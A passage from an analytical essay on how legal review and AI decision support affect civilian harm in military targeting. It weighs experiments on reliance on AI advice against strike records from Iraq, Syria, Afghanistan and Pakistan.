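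*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical article about the same results, goes further, arguing that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. It proposes a virtue ethics approach to proportionality, which starts from good character instead of rules or consequences. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply. One objection is that the experts are sensitive to relevant facts, so they can still tell a commander which facts count and which of two plans is easier to justify. Another is that officers of good character may disagree about numbers just as much as academics do.

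Armed forces could get more consistent answers by fixing a numeric threshold in advance. The old US casualty cut-off was one such threshold, but it determined only who made the decision. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch research institute, connects AI decision support with a wider tendency to turn complex legal and ethical judgements into numeric thresholds. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, however, and the experts in these experiments could not agree on one.

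AI reviewers might hide disagreement among human experts. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared language models with people on difficult legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were generally in line with human ones but varied far less. On a question about the detention of immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94 per cent of pairings. The questions were not about strikes, but if models' answers about strikes also vary little, a commander who consulted several models could see a consensus that does not exist among human experts.

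### From a questionnaire to a headquarters

Participants in these experiments judged invented cases alone, with no commander waiting for a decision. A legal adviser in a headquarters can ask how old the imagery is or suggest striking at night, and may change the plan before judging it. Talking to colleagues might bring lawyers' answers closer together, either because they hear better reasons or because junior officers give way. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues expect the facts to matter more, and political views less, in real decisions than in their experiment. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

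A bigger problem is that most of the experts were academics, students or civilian lawyers, and the officers in the 2020 study were not chosen for being legal advisers. Serving military lawyers may think differently. The legal philosopher David Luban describes military and humanitarian lawyers as two communities that systematically disagree, because the first start from military necessity and the second from human dignity and human rights. *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) describes some US military lawyers who are developing their own account of how the law would apply in a large war against an opponent such as China. Lawyers who share training and doctrine may well agree more than academics from 11 countries do, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right, for the same reason that nine similar AI judges provide only about as much evidence as two independent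 ones.

The experiment closest to a study of serving advisers is *Chaplains and the Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*, which surveyed US Army chaplains about hypothetical drone strikes. The chaplains were less likely to consider a strike legal if it took place outside a declared theatre of operations, even when strict limits protected civilians. Their views on legality and morality usually aligned. Among the other influences on those views, combat experience was the strongest.

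Evidence on bias from outside the military is more encouraging. Van Aaken and Sarel (2025), in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, gave administrative judges, law students and other students legal cases framed in different ways. The framing hardly affected the judges' proportionality decisions, although they were susceptible to other psychological effects in unrelated decisions. Legal training and experience may therefore protect a reviewer from a slanted summary. However, judges who resist framing can still disagree with one another, and the study did not test them on decisions about whether to allow a strike, made within minutes.

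None of these experiments measured how advice affects the person who receives it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which officers decided the same cases with and without a lawyer's help. A military staff college could run one by giving every officer in a class the same target folders and randomly assigning a legal adviser to half the officers.

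## Experiments on people reviewing AI advice

There are no experiments with legal advice, but researchers have often tested how people respond to advice from an AI system. *Over-reliance* means following the system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting its answer when it is right. Under-reliance can come from *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to distrust a machine even when it is more accurate than a person. Either mistake can be fatal, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's computer system, which had identified the plane correctly.

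### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The civilians' answers came from an earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), for which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. They found that automation bias was most common among people who knew something about AI but not much.

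Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each plane belonged to their own country or an adversary. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether its source had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

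| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI in an easier round when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a right AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets relied on the AI less than the civilians did, and changed their answers less often in general. Their rate of changing answers was about three-fifths of the civilians' in both sets of figures the paper gives (14 against 23 per cent, and 6.5 against 11.6 per cent). Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the source was well tested (8.5 per cent) as when it was not (4.6 per cent), but whether the advice came from a machine or a person made almost no difference to them. Neither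 factor affected how often the civilians changed their answers.

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets and civilians were equally prone to it. However, the row is probably weak evidence of distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 520 rounds with advice. The paper reports 516, so the total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The AI was right in about 258 of the 516, and cadets did not switch in 229 of those, presumably because most had already given the right answer. The experiment is much better evidence about over-reliance than under-reliance.

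It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest that military training and education about AI helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Greater skill at the task could also explain the difference. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, about the same as guessing, and people who can't tell the planes apart have good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. None of those factors predicted automation bias, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The cadets were also volunteers from one country who took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar.

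### Adding a second opinion

A legal adviser gives the commander a second opinion on a target that software may have proposed. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested a simple version of this with online workers, who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model suggested an answer for each review and was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw the answer of another worker, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's suggestion.

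The second opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI but caused under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. Both effects were larger when the second worker disagreed with the AI more often. In signal detection terms, people became more willing to reject the AI's answers but no better at identifying the wrong ones. A second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether people were told the second opinion came from a person or another AI. In two of its four versions, people with a second opinion were less accurate than people who had only the AI.

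Some of these second opinions were poor. The workers who disagreed most with the AI agreed with it on only six of 20 reviews (30 per cent). The AI judged 15 of the 20 correctly, so each of these workers could have judged at most 11 correctly. An imagery analyst should do better, so their objections should cause less under-reliance on the AI.

In a third experiment, 336 people could choose when to see a second opinion. Those who asked at least once showed less over-reliance on the AI than comparable people who had only the AI, and no more under-reliance. This held only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, and people who chose to ask may have differed from the rest in other ways. A commander who asks for a second opinion only when in doubt will not get one on the errors that raise no doubt, which are the most dangerous.

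Group discussion, by contrast, increased over-reliance. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. All of them saw the prediction made by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several US states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone, and 92 groups of two or three discussed each case in a chat room until they agreed. When the tool was wrong, groups followed it 68 per cent of the time and individuals 53 per cent. When it was right, groups rejected it 24 per cent of the time and individuals 37 per cent. These effects roughly cancelled out, so groups were not significantly more accurate than individuals.

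The chat logs suggest that groups repeated the tool's errors because some began by discussing its prediction and some used it to break ties. Groups whose members had weighed earlier cases differently relied on the tool less but were no more accurate.

The two studies may have reached opposite results because Lu's second workers had not seen the AI's answer, whereas everyone in Chiang's groups saw it before the discussion. The tasks also differed, so this explanation is uncertain, but it fits the earlier point that a second reviewer adds less if both reviewers start from the same source. A lawyer and an intelligence officer who discuss a target with the system's nomination on the screen are in much the same position as Chiang's groups.

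### Several AI advisers

Some recent experiments add more AI systems instead of a second person. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 online workers in Japan to predict people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people on a speed date would want to meet again. Participants gave a first answer, read the advice of one, three or five AI models, each right 70 per cent of the time, and then decided. In two of the three tasks, participants made more accurate decisions with three models than with one, and five brought no further gain.

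The table shows what people did with three advisers when their own first answer differed from the majority's.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong** | | | |
| All three AIs agreed | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| One AI dissented | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| **Switched to the right answer when the majority was right** | | | |
| All three AIs agreed | 90% | 54% | 59% |
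| One AI dissented | 46% | 31% | 37% |

A single dissent greatly reduced over-reliance, but it also made people more likely to reject good advice. Some deference to a unanimous panel is reasonable, since independent advisers who agree are more likely to be right. But AI models often make the same mistakes, as the experiments with AI judges showed, and a person who sees three matching answers can't tell how independent they are.

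The best results come from quiz players. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams gave a first answer, saw several AI answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final one. The rate of over-reliance was 1.7 per cent and of under-reliance 3.9 per cent, and the teams were more accurate than either people or AI alone. When they revised answers, they cited agreement between the AIs in 55 per cent of decisions and their own knowledge in 35 per cent. A right quiz answer is often easy to recognise once someone suggests it, but a targeting reviewer can seldom tell so easily whether a van belongs to a family or a rocket crew.

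Explanations can make people more likely to agree with an AI. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people making moral decisions conformed to an AI that gave reasons about as much as they did to a human majority, but the AI's answers alone had little influence. Military lawyers are supposed to ask for reasons. If software writes those reasons, a lawyer may find a weak nomination more convincing.

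### Time pressure

Strike cells often have only minutes to decide, and time pressure seems to make people rely more on a machine's answer, at least if they see it before forming their own. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave people logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 2023). Some saw an AI's recommendation before deciding, some saw it after giving a first answer, some had no AI, and some had a mixture.

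In an experiment with 316 people, those who saw the AI's answer first and were under time pressure over-relied on it more, and answered faster, than the other groups. People without time pressure did not show this pattern. An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timer on and off in five-minute blocks. People changed their behaviour when the timer first appeared and largely kept the new behaviour after it had gone. If that also happens in a headquarters, staff who spend most of their time on urgent strikes may bring the same habits to planned ones.

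Relying more on AI advice does not always lead to more errors, because the advice may be good. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that when people had the least time, they followed a face recognition system most and it improved their accuracy most. Time pressure did not make them significantly more likely to accept the system's errors, but the simulated system made few, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a small experiment on the analysis of tissue samples, found that time pressure modestly raised the average weight that 28 participants gave to an AI's estimate, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

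*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, mentions earlier research that seems to conflict with this finding. In that research, people were more likely to abandon their first decision for the AI's when they had more time. Anchoring could explain both findings. People tend to start from the first answer they have and adjust it with effort, and under time pressure they stop adjusting sooner. They therefore stay closer to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. On this account, a time limit makes it more important who judges first.

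### Who judges first

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's is a common proposal for reducing over-reliance. It worked in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. An independent answer gives people something to compare the advice with, but it can also commit them to a mistake and lead them to reject good advice. Swaroop and colleagues raise a similar concern that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after working out their own answer. They cite *Who Goes First?* (2022), a medical imaging experiment that also found that answering first did not change how long people spent on the task.

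However, judging before seeing the AI's answer takes longer, which is a drawback in urgent work. Under time pressure, Swaroop's participants were quickest when they saw the AI's answer first, and about as accurate as with the other kinds of AI help. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* warns that safeguards that work by slowing people down may not suit emergencies. A strike cell faces the same problem with moving trucks.

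*Beyond AI advice* shows how much people stick to their first answers. It proposes that when a person and an AI disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer should break the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure, rather than testing it live, using more than 41,000 existing decisions from ten datasets on topics including skin cancer, false news and rearrest. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision.

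The tiebreak was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall. Its advantage came from the 77 per cent of cases in which the AI was right. Applying the reported averages to 1,000 cases shows the trade-off.

| Disagreements in 1,000 cases | AI's answer adopted when one person takes advice | AI's answer adopted when a second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (about 210) | 71 | 149 |
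| AI wrong, first person right (about 130) | 26 | 69 |

The tiebreak adopts 78 more right answers from the AI and 43 more wrong ones. The second person rejected the AI's errors in only 47 per cent of cases. Cases that are hard for an AI are evidently often hard for people too. People who took advice kept their right answers 80 per cent of the time, though largely because they rarely changed their minds.

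Suppose that a targeting AI mostly proposes strikes, so that adopting its wrong answers means hitting wrong targets and rejecting its right ones means forgoing sound strikes. On these figures, the tiebreak would be the worse procedure if a wrong strike were more than about 1.8 times as bad as wrongly stopping a sound one. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 60 per cent of visible errors, treated a wrong strike as 11 times as bad. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the ten datasets contain both missed cases and false alarms. But it is consistent with the researchers' finding that the tiebreak detected more true cases in all ten datasets and correctly dismissed more of the others in only half.

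A headquarters could use disagreement between a lawyer or analyst and the AI to identify targets that need another look, without putting the decision to a vote. In the same 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong in about 38 per cent of those where the first person disagrees with it, and in 15 per cent of those where they agree. The reviewer would have to judge the evidence first, so staff would need to withhold the system's score and ranking until the reviewer had written down a view. The reviewer would still know that the target had been put forward, so the judgement would be only partly independent.

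### Students, online workers and doctors

Professionals resist wrong AI advice better than amateurs, but often only slightly. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers answered questions about teaching. When they saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66 per cent of the time and online workers 76 per cent. When the AI gave written reasons alone, the two groups did not differ significantly.

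Experience seems to matter more in medicine. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used an index in which a value above 1 means the AI misled people towards wrong diagnoses of ear infections. The index fell from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of experience. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that even very experienced radiologists rated only 46 per cent of mammograms correctly, down from 82 per cent, when a suggestion that appeared to come from an AI was wrong.

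These professionals were working in their own fields. A legal adviser reviewing an AI's claim about what a building contains is an expert in law, not imagery, and may judge the claim more like an online worker than a radiologist. The medical results apply better to imagery analysts. Cadets are future officers but are years away from approving strikes, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid-career and senior officers.

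The systems in these experiments were also wrong unusually often. The AI gave bad advice in a quarter of Lu's film reviews and in half of the West Point rounds that included AI advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems, so over-reliance on an accurate targeting system could be worse than it was in these experiments.

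Most participants in these experiments risked only a few cents or a fraction of a course grade, and it isn't clear that higher stakes would make people more careful. When *Raising the Stakes* (2025) increased the stakes, people tended to defer to wrong advice more, though this was a trend and not a firm result. Being watched may reduce reliance. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers accepted roughly 14 per cent fewer AI recommendations if someone evaluating them could see how much they relied on the AI. But a lawyer might react differently if the person watching is a commander who trusts the system and wants an answer quickly.

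*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how software developers supervise AI agents, criticizes most oversight experiments for using artificial checking tasks. For a legal adviser, the most important difference is that participants in these tasks usually made the decision themselves, while an adviser has to persuade someone else. In Lu's experiments, the second opinion was only "positive" or "negative", and nobody could ask the other worker why. A lawyer can explain an objection and ask for another drone pass, which should help a commander tell good warnings from bad ones. But the lawyer may be several ranks below the commander, whereas nobody in Chiang's chat rooms outranked anyone else.

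## What strike records show about review and civilian harm

Unlike the experiments, strike records describe real decisions, but they mostly cover strikes that went ahead. If staff drop a target because of a lawyer's question, there is no strike and no harm to count. Casualty records therefore include the errors that reviewers missed but very few of those they caught.

### Causes of harm in planned strikes

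McNeal, in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, reports that fewer than 1 per cent of pre-planned operations that followed the collateral damage estimation process caused collateral damage. When collateral damage did occur, failed positive identification accounted for 70 per cent of it, weapon malfunction for 22 per cent, and proportionality decisions, in which someone consciously judged that the military advantage outweighed the harm, for 8 per cent. McNeal drew on public documents and field interviews, but the summary of findings does not give the period covered or the number of cases.

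Malfunctions caused 22 per cent of the harm, and no legal reviewer could have prevented them, because nothing in a target folder shows that a bomb's guidance will fail. A reviewer could have seen the risk in the proportionality cases, but it is debatable how many of those were errors. In each, a commander knew that civilians would probably die and decided to strike anyway, and the experiments with legal experts suggest that another lawyer might have given different advice.

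The remaining 70 per cent came from failed identification, and the figures do not show how much of it a lawyer could have caught. If the case for striking the warehouse rested on one old report, a lawyer who asked about its date and source could have exposed that weakness. If the folder described a family loading furniture as fighters loading rockets, the lawyer would have needed some reason to doubt the description. An imagery analyst or someone who knew the neighbourhood would have had a better chance of spotting the error.

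Lawyers may have prevented most of the excessive strikes or prompted staff to choose smaller bombs, so the small share for proportionality does not mean that legal advice on it achieves little. The rate of under 1 per cent is also hard to interpret without a rate for comparable strikes that nobody reviewed.

### Errors in the military's casualty files

More detail is available for the war against Islamic State. In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) analysed more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan, a journalist, obtained the assessments by suing the Defense Department. The military had judged a little over 200 of the reports "credible", meaning a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. For the *New York Times*, Khan also compared the files with evidence on the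 ground at 60 sites where the military had found reports credible and about three dozen others.

Hathaway and Khan describe five kinds of error. The categories overlap, and some of the figures count incidents while others count people.

| Error | In the military's files | At the sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| Staff mistook civilians for fighters | 4% of credible cases | 17% of incidents |
| Staff did not detect civilians who were there | About a fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases, and nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
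| The strike set off a secondary explosion | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon's release | More than half of credible cases, but 10% of casualties | – |
| The proportionality assessment was questionable | At least a quarter of casualties | – |

The most common case in the files is someone walking into the area after a weapon is released, probably because the strike video shows it. A reviewer could rarely have prevented these deaths, though one assessment recommended adding a surveillance aircraft with a wider view.

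Failure to detect civilians accounted for far more of the harm at the sites visited, and a reviewer's questions could have made a difference in these cases. Staff often concluded that a building held no civilians after watching it for only a few seconds. In one case, the folder for a supposed headquarters relied on a single report almost six months old and contained a warning that the intelligence was insufficient. Anyone who read the folder could have seen the problem, but the target still passed its final review.

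Secondary explosions are harder for a reviewer to anticipate because the damage estimate leaves them out. A lawyer who relies on the estimate could still ask what is likely to happen when a bomb hits a building full of explosives.

Misidentification accounts for 70 per cent of the harm in McNeal's account but 4 per cent of credible cases in Hathaway and Khan's. McNeal may have counted undetected civilians as failures of identification, and the two accounts may cover different wars. The files may also miss many misidentifications, because a unit that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will usually record a dead fighter. Misidentification's share was higher at the sites visited, which supports this explanation.

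The two proportionality figures, 8 per cent and at least a quarter, probably differ because the studies defined the category differently. McNeal counted deliberate trade-offs, whereas Hathaway and Khan included any case that raised questions about how staff had weighed the harm. For instance, before a 2016 strike in Mosul, staff classed ten children near the target as passing through. One participant in the validation meeting argued that they probably lived there, but the strike went ahead and killed children. In the earlier model, this failure falls under f, the chance that a warning changes the decision, because the reviewer did catch the error.

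It is also unclear from the files what it means for a strike to have "followed the process". After one strike, the US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that staff had spent hours reworking the plan until its damage estimate allowed them to proceed, and called this standard practice in that war. Reworking a plan can be good practice if it leads to a safer weapon, but Hathaway and Khan found that commanders also pressed staff for unrealistically low estimates. In another case, planners saw three children on the roof of a house and sent the plan back. It returned the next day with the children included and the house reclassified as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that could justify the extra risk without approval from a higher authority.

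### Harm missing from the records

The military can only count harm that it learns about. At the sites Khan visited, reporters verified nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the coalition had acknowledged. Investigators relied mainly on short videos filmed to check whether a strike had destroyed its target, which do not show people buried inside a building. Officials had visited the site in only one of the 1,300 files.

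In January 2019, according to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon acknowledged 1,190 civilian deaths from air strikes in Iraq and Syria since 2014, while the monitoring group Airwars counted at least 7,200. A backlog accounted for part of the difference. Human Rights First's *Pentagon Civilian Casualties Report Contains Glaring Gaps* (2018) notes that five months into 2018, the Pentagon had not assessed 450 reports from 2017.

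Undercounting civilian deaths makes the rate of harm look lower than it is. CJTF-OIR's *Combined Joint Task Force* (2020), a report from the headquarters of the coalition against Islamic State, lists 34,826 strikes and at least 1,377 civilian deaths between August 2014 and April 2020, or one acknowledged death for every 25 strikes. If the ratio between the Airwars and Pentagon counts held for the whole period, there would be about one death for every four strikes.

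A rate like McNeal's can also appear in official files for a campaign in which most strikes were urgent. If two-thirds of the coalition's strikes had taken place by January 2018, the roughly 200 credible incidents in Khan's files would be about 1 per cent of the strikes up to then. Jones estimates that about 85 per cent of targets in that campaign were dynamic. A figure of 1 per cent in military records is therefore weak evidence that full review reduced civilian harm.

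Undercounting could distort a comparison between planned and urgent strikes in either direction. Urgent strikes may leave investigators little to examine. In a US assessment published by Airwars (2022), officials explained that there was "minimal supporting intelligence to review" because the target, a weapons cache in Syria, was truly dynamic. Planned strikes, however, often hit buildings, where video is least likely to show the dead.

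Official reviews have had the same difficulty. In late 2017 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a study of civilian casualties from US air and artillery strikes in the Middle East, Afghanistan and Africa between 2015 and 2017. Researchers at the National Defense University finished it in April 2018 and concluded that delegating the authority to approve strikes was not a major factor in the rise in casualties during the war against Islamic State.

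The study's finding on delegation is weak evidence that it makes little difference who approves a strike or how senior the staff around them are. Just Security points out that the study explicitly did not try to explain what caused the rise. As far as the released text shows, the study also did not compare similar strikes approved at different levels.

The researchers also concluded that identification procedures did not increase the risk to civilians, but two members of the study group disagreed. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations* quotes their objection that interviews are unlikely to reveal misidentifications, since "military personnel are generally unaware of misidentifications when they occur". They therefore expected systematic undercounting. Their argument is persuasive and also applies to McNeal's field interviews,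 although McNeal still found misidentification to be the main cause.

Later records are no better suited to measuring the effect of review. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to US operations in 2025, all from three air strikes in Yemen. Another 15 incidents in Yemen were still under assessment. For one of the three strikes, the table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, but the text gives 47 dead and 68 injured, which would reduce the total to 132 deaths. The report gives each strike's date and place but not whether it was deliberate or dynamic, or who reviewed it.

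The same report raises the civilian death toll of an April 2018 strike in Somalia from two to three. U.S. Africa Command first announced that the strike had killed no civilians. A year later it acknowledged two deaths, after discovering that staff had failed to pass on an internal assessment.

### Planned and urgent strikes

The clearest comparison between deliberate and dynamic strikes comes from Afghanistan. For *Troops in Contact* (2008), Human Rights Watch built a database of every air strike reported there between November 2005 and July 2008. It took casualty figures from the United Nations, the Afghan human rights commission, hospitals, the press and an office that advised aid groups on security.

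| Period | Air strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed | Of those strikes, planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 | 116 | 1, possibly |
| 2007 | 22 | 321 | 1 |
| January–July 2008 | 12 | at least 119 | 0 |

Planned strikes thus made up at most two of the 47, and killed 11 of the at least 556 people who died. One of the two may have been a rocket attack. JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper by the analyst Larry Lewis for the US Joint Staff, describes a similar pattern in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An independent assessment found pre-planned attacks relatively effective at sparing civilians, and most concerns were about hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders in cities.

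Human Rights Watch does not give the total number of planned strikes, which is needed to compare the risk of each kind of strike. If planned strikes made up 4 per cent of all strikes, they were about as likely as the others to kill civilians. If they made up 15 per cent, as in the later war against Islamic State, they were about a quarter as likely to do so.

Even a large difference in civilian harm between planned strikes and strikes supporting troops under fire would not show what the reviewers contributed, because the strikes also differed in other ways. In Human Rights Watch's *Airstrikes*, a chapter of the same report, NATO lawyers describe staff watching a planned target for hours or days to look for civilians. When troops were under fire, one of the only checks was a quick damage estimate by the controller on the ground, who might also be under fire. But planned strikes also had more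 intelligence behind them, and they were usually easier to postpone or cancel than strikes to defend soldiers under attack.

The strikes with the most review also had the most time, which alone would reduce errors. McNeal explains that pre-planned operations must go through the full damage estimate, unlike close air support for troops. A fairer test would compare strikes on stationary targets, with no troops in danger, that received different amounts of review.

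The lawyers who spoke to Human Rights Watch thought missing information was the main problem. One senior US military lawyer said US forces would never bomb a compound if they knew civilians were inside: "Problems happen when we don't know." Lewis similarly found that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. It often began when troops believed someone was showing hostile intent, for example by digging beside a road. The most important errors in that war therefore often arose when there was little time for review, although Lewis's finding covers checkpoint shootings as well as air strikes.

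Another study by Lewis shows how much the choice of denominator matters. It used classified data from mid-2010 to mid-2011 (dates from Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan*). According to Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, Lewis found that drones and crewed aircraft caused about the same number of civilian casualties per *incident*, but drones were about ten times as likely to cause them per *engagement*. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose both kinds of aircraft typically kill three civilians when an attack goes wrong, which happens in one of every 20 drone attacks and one of every 200 jet attacks. The average per incident is three for both, which hides the difference in how often attacks go wrong. Drone crews can usually watch a target for longer than a jet pilot can, so the result also suggests that watching for longer does not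 by itself make a strike safe.

### Afghanistan before and after the rules changed

Lawyers routinely worked in US operations centres throughout the war in Afghanistan, but the harm that international forces caused rose and fell considerably. By the end of 2008, the United States and its allies were responsible for nearly 40 per cent of civilian deaths, according to UN data cited in Reid's *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm*. A participant in the reforms that followed writes, in the foreword to another report that Reid co-wrote, that that share fell from 39 per cent in 2008 to 9 per cent in 2012.

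The fall in the share seems to reflect a real improvement rather than only more killing by the other side. If international forces had killed as many civilians in 2012 as in 2008, everyone else would have had to kill about six and a half times as many as they did in 2008 for the share to fall that far. Lewis also reports that the NATO-led force caused fewer casualties, and that its air strikes caused fewer per incident on average. However, Lewis notes that reliable military counts only began in 2009.

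The reduction in civilian harm is hard to attribute to any one reform. *Recounting the Dead* describes how commanders issued directives limiting air strikes, changed the rules for approaching vehicles, and set up a team to study casualties and pass lessons into training. Lewis adds that operations alongside Afghan troops tended to harm fewer civilians. The foreword's author considers emphasis by leaders, training, and data analysis and feedback the most important factors. The commander's legal adviser helped draft the reforms, so a lawyer may have prevented more harm by shaping the rules than by reviewing individual strikes, but there is no way to measure this.

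Before 2009, legal advisers often covered civilian casualties in training by briefing troops on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Some forces told Lewis's organisation that these briefings met the legal requirements but were inadequate for reducing casualties. This is unsurprising, because a lawyer who checks only whether a strike is lawful has no reason to object to a lawful strike that could be avoided.

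Earlier directives show why short comparisons can mislead. In July 2007, NATO and the United States promised to use smaller bombs and delay more attacks. Human Rights Watch counted 49 deaths in the last five months of that year, far fewer than earlier in the year, even though the tonnage of bombs had increased. But at least 119 civilians died in the first seven months of 2008. The policy would have looked successful at the end of 2007, but Lewis judges that it did not reduce the most serious incidents.

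The US later relaxed its rules of engagement, in 2017, and Crawford (2020) argues in *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020* that this greatly increased civilian casualties. Civilian deaths from US-led air strikes rose by 330 per cent between the last year of the Obama administration and the last full year of data under the Trump administration. Compared with the previous ten years, the increase in 2017–2019 was 95 per cent, so the larger figure partly reflects a low starting point.

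Both figures count total deaths, not deaths per strike. Crawford also describes all sides escalating as they sought leverage in peace talks, and more bombing would kill more people even under unchanged rules. Still, having lawyers involved evidently did not keep harm steady. Reviewers apply the rules they are given, and looser rules leave them fewer grounds to object.

### The "near certainty" standard in Pakistan

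The closest thing to a causal estimate comes from US drone strikes in Pakistan. In May 2013, President Obama announced stricter conditions for strikes outside declared war zones. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed near certainty that they had identified the target and that no civilians would die. The earlier standard, "reasonable certainty", had allowed for some civilian deaths.

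Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, tested the effect with a regression discontinuity design. This method fits one trend to the months before a policy began and another to the months after, then measures the jump between them at the starting date. If nothing else changed suddenly then, the jump estimates the policy's effect. They used casualty data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, taking the midpoint of its high and low estimates for each strike.

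Officials told the researchers that the new standard was in use well before the announcement, so the researchers set the starting date at July 2011. They estimated that the standard reduced civilian deaths by about 12 a month, or two per strike. They also ran a simulation that replaced the results of later strikes with random draws from earlier ones under Obama, and from this they estimated that the standard averted 320 deaths.

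| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Civilian deaths | 607 | 90 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Strikes per month | 5.2 | 3.2 |

A drop in the number of strikes cannot explain the large fall in deaths per strike. A single disaster cannot explain it either, because the earlier average would still be about two without an attack in October 2006 that killed 81 people.

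Whether the standard caused the fall is less certain. Under the study's most cautious calculation, a sudden change at least as large as the one measured would occur by chance 7 to 23 per cent of the time, depending on the outcome and period used. Raman and colleagues found a clear sudden change only in the monthly figures, not in the data for individual strikes. Their strike totals are also inconsistent, at 351 in the text and 430 in the table.

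The choice of date is a more serious weakness. Raman and colleagues confirmed July 2011 partly by searching the casualty data for the point where the trend changed. A test at a date chosen this way is likely to find a jump whatever caused it. Officials also pointed to July 2011 in interviews, which provides separate support. But Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the exact date is unknown and that guidance on the new standard spread over about a year. During those years, drone technology improved, militants may have changed their behaviour, and the most dangerous leaders were already dead. Raman and colleagues argue against these explanations because the number of strikes and of combatant deaths did not jump at the same date. However, a gradual improvement in intelligence could reduce civilian deaths without changing either number.

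If the standard worked, review was probably part of the reason. Raman and colleagues say the standard brought closer scrutiny of the intelligence officer's assessment, the damage estimate and the legal advice. They did not measure how much each contributed. Their account also draws on military procedure, although the CIA directed the strikes in Pakistan. CNA, the research organisation where Lewis worked, found that drone strikes in Pakistan were on average more likely to harm civilians than military drone strikes in Afghanistan, but it noted key differences between the campaigns.

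The standard also gave reviewers an easier question. The five lawyers in the earlier example would have accepted anywhere from 1 to 50 civilian deaths for the same warehouse. With a limit of zero, they would only have to agree on whether anyone is likely to be inside, not on how many deaths destroying the rockets would justify.

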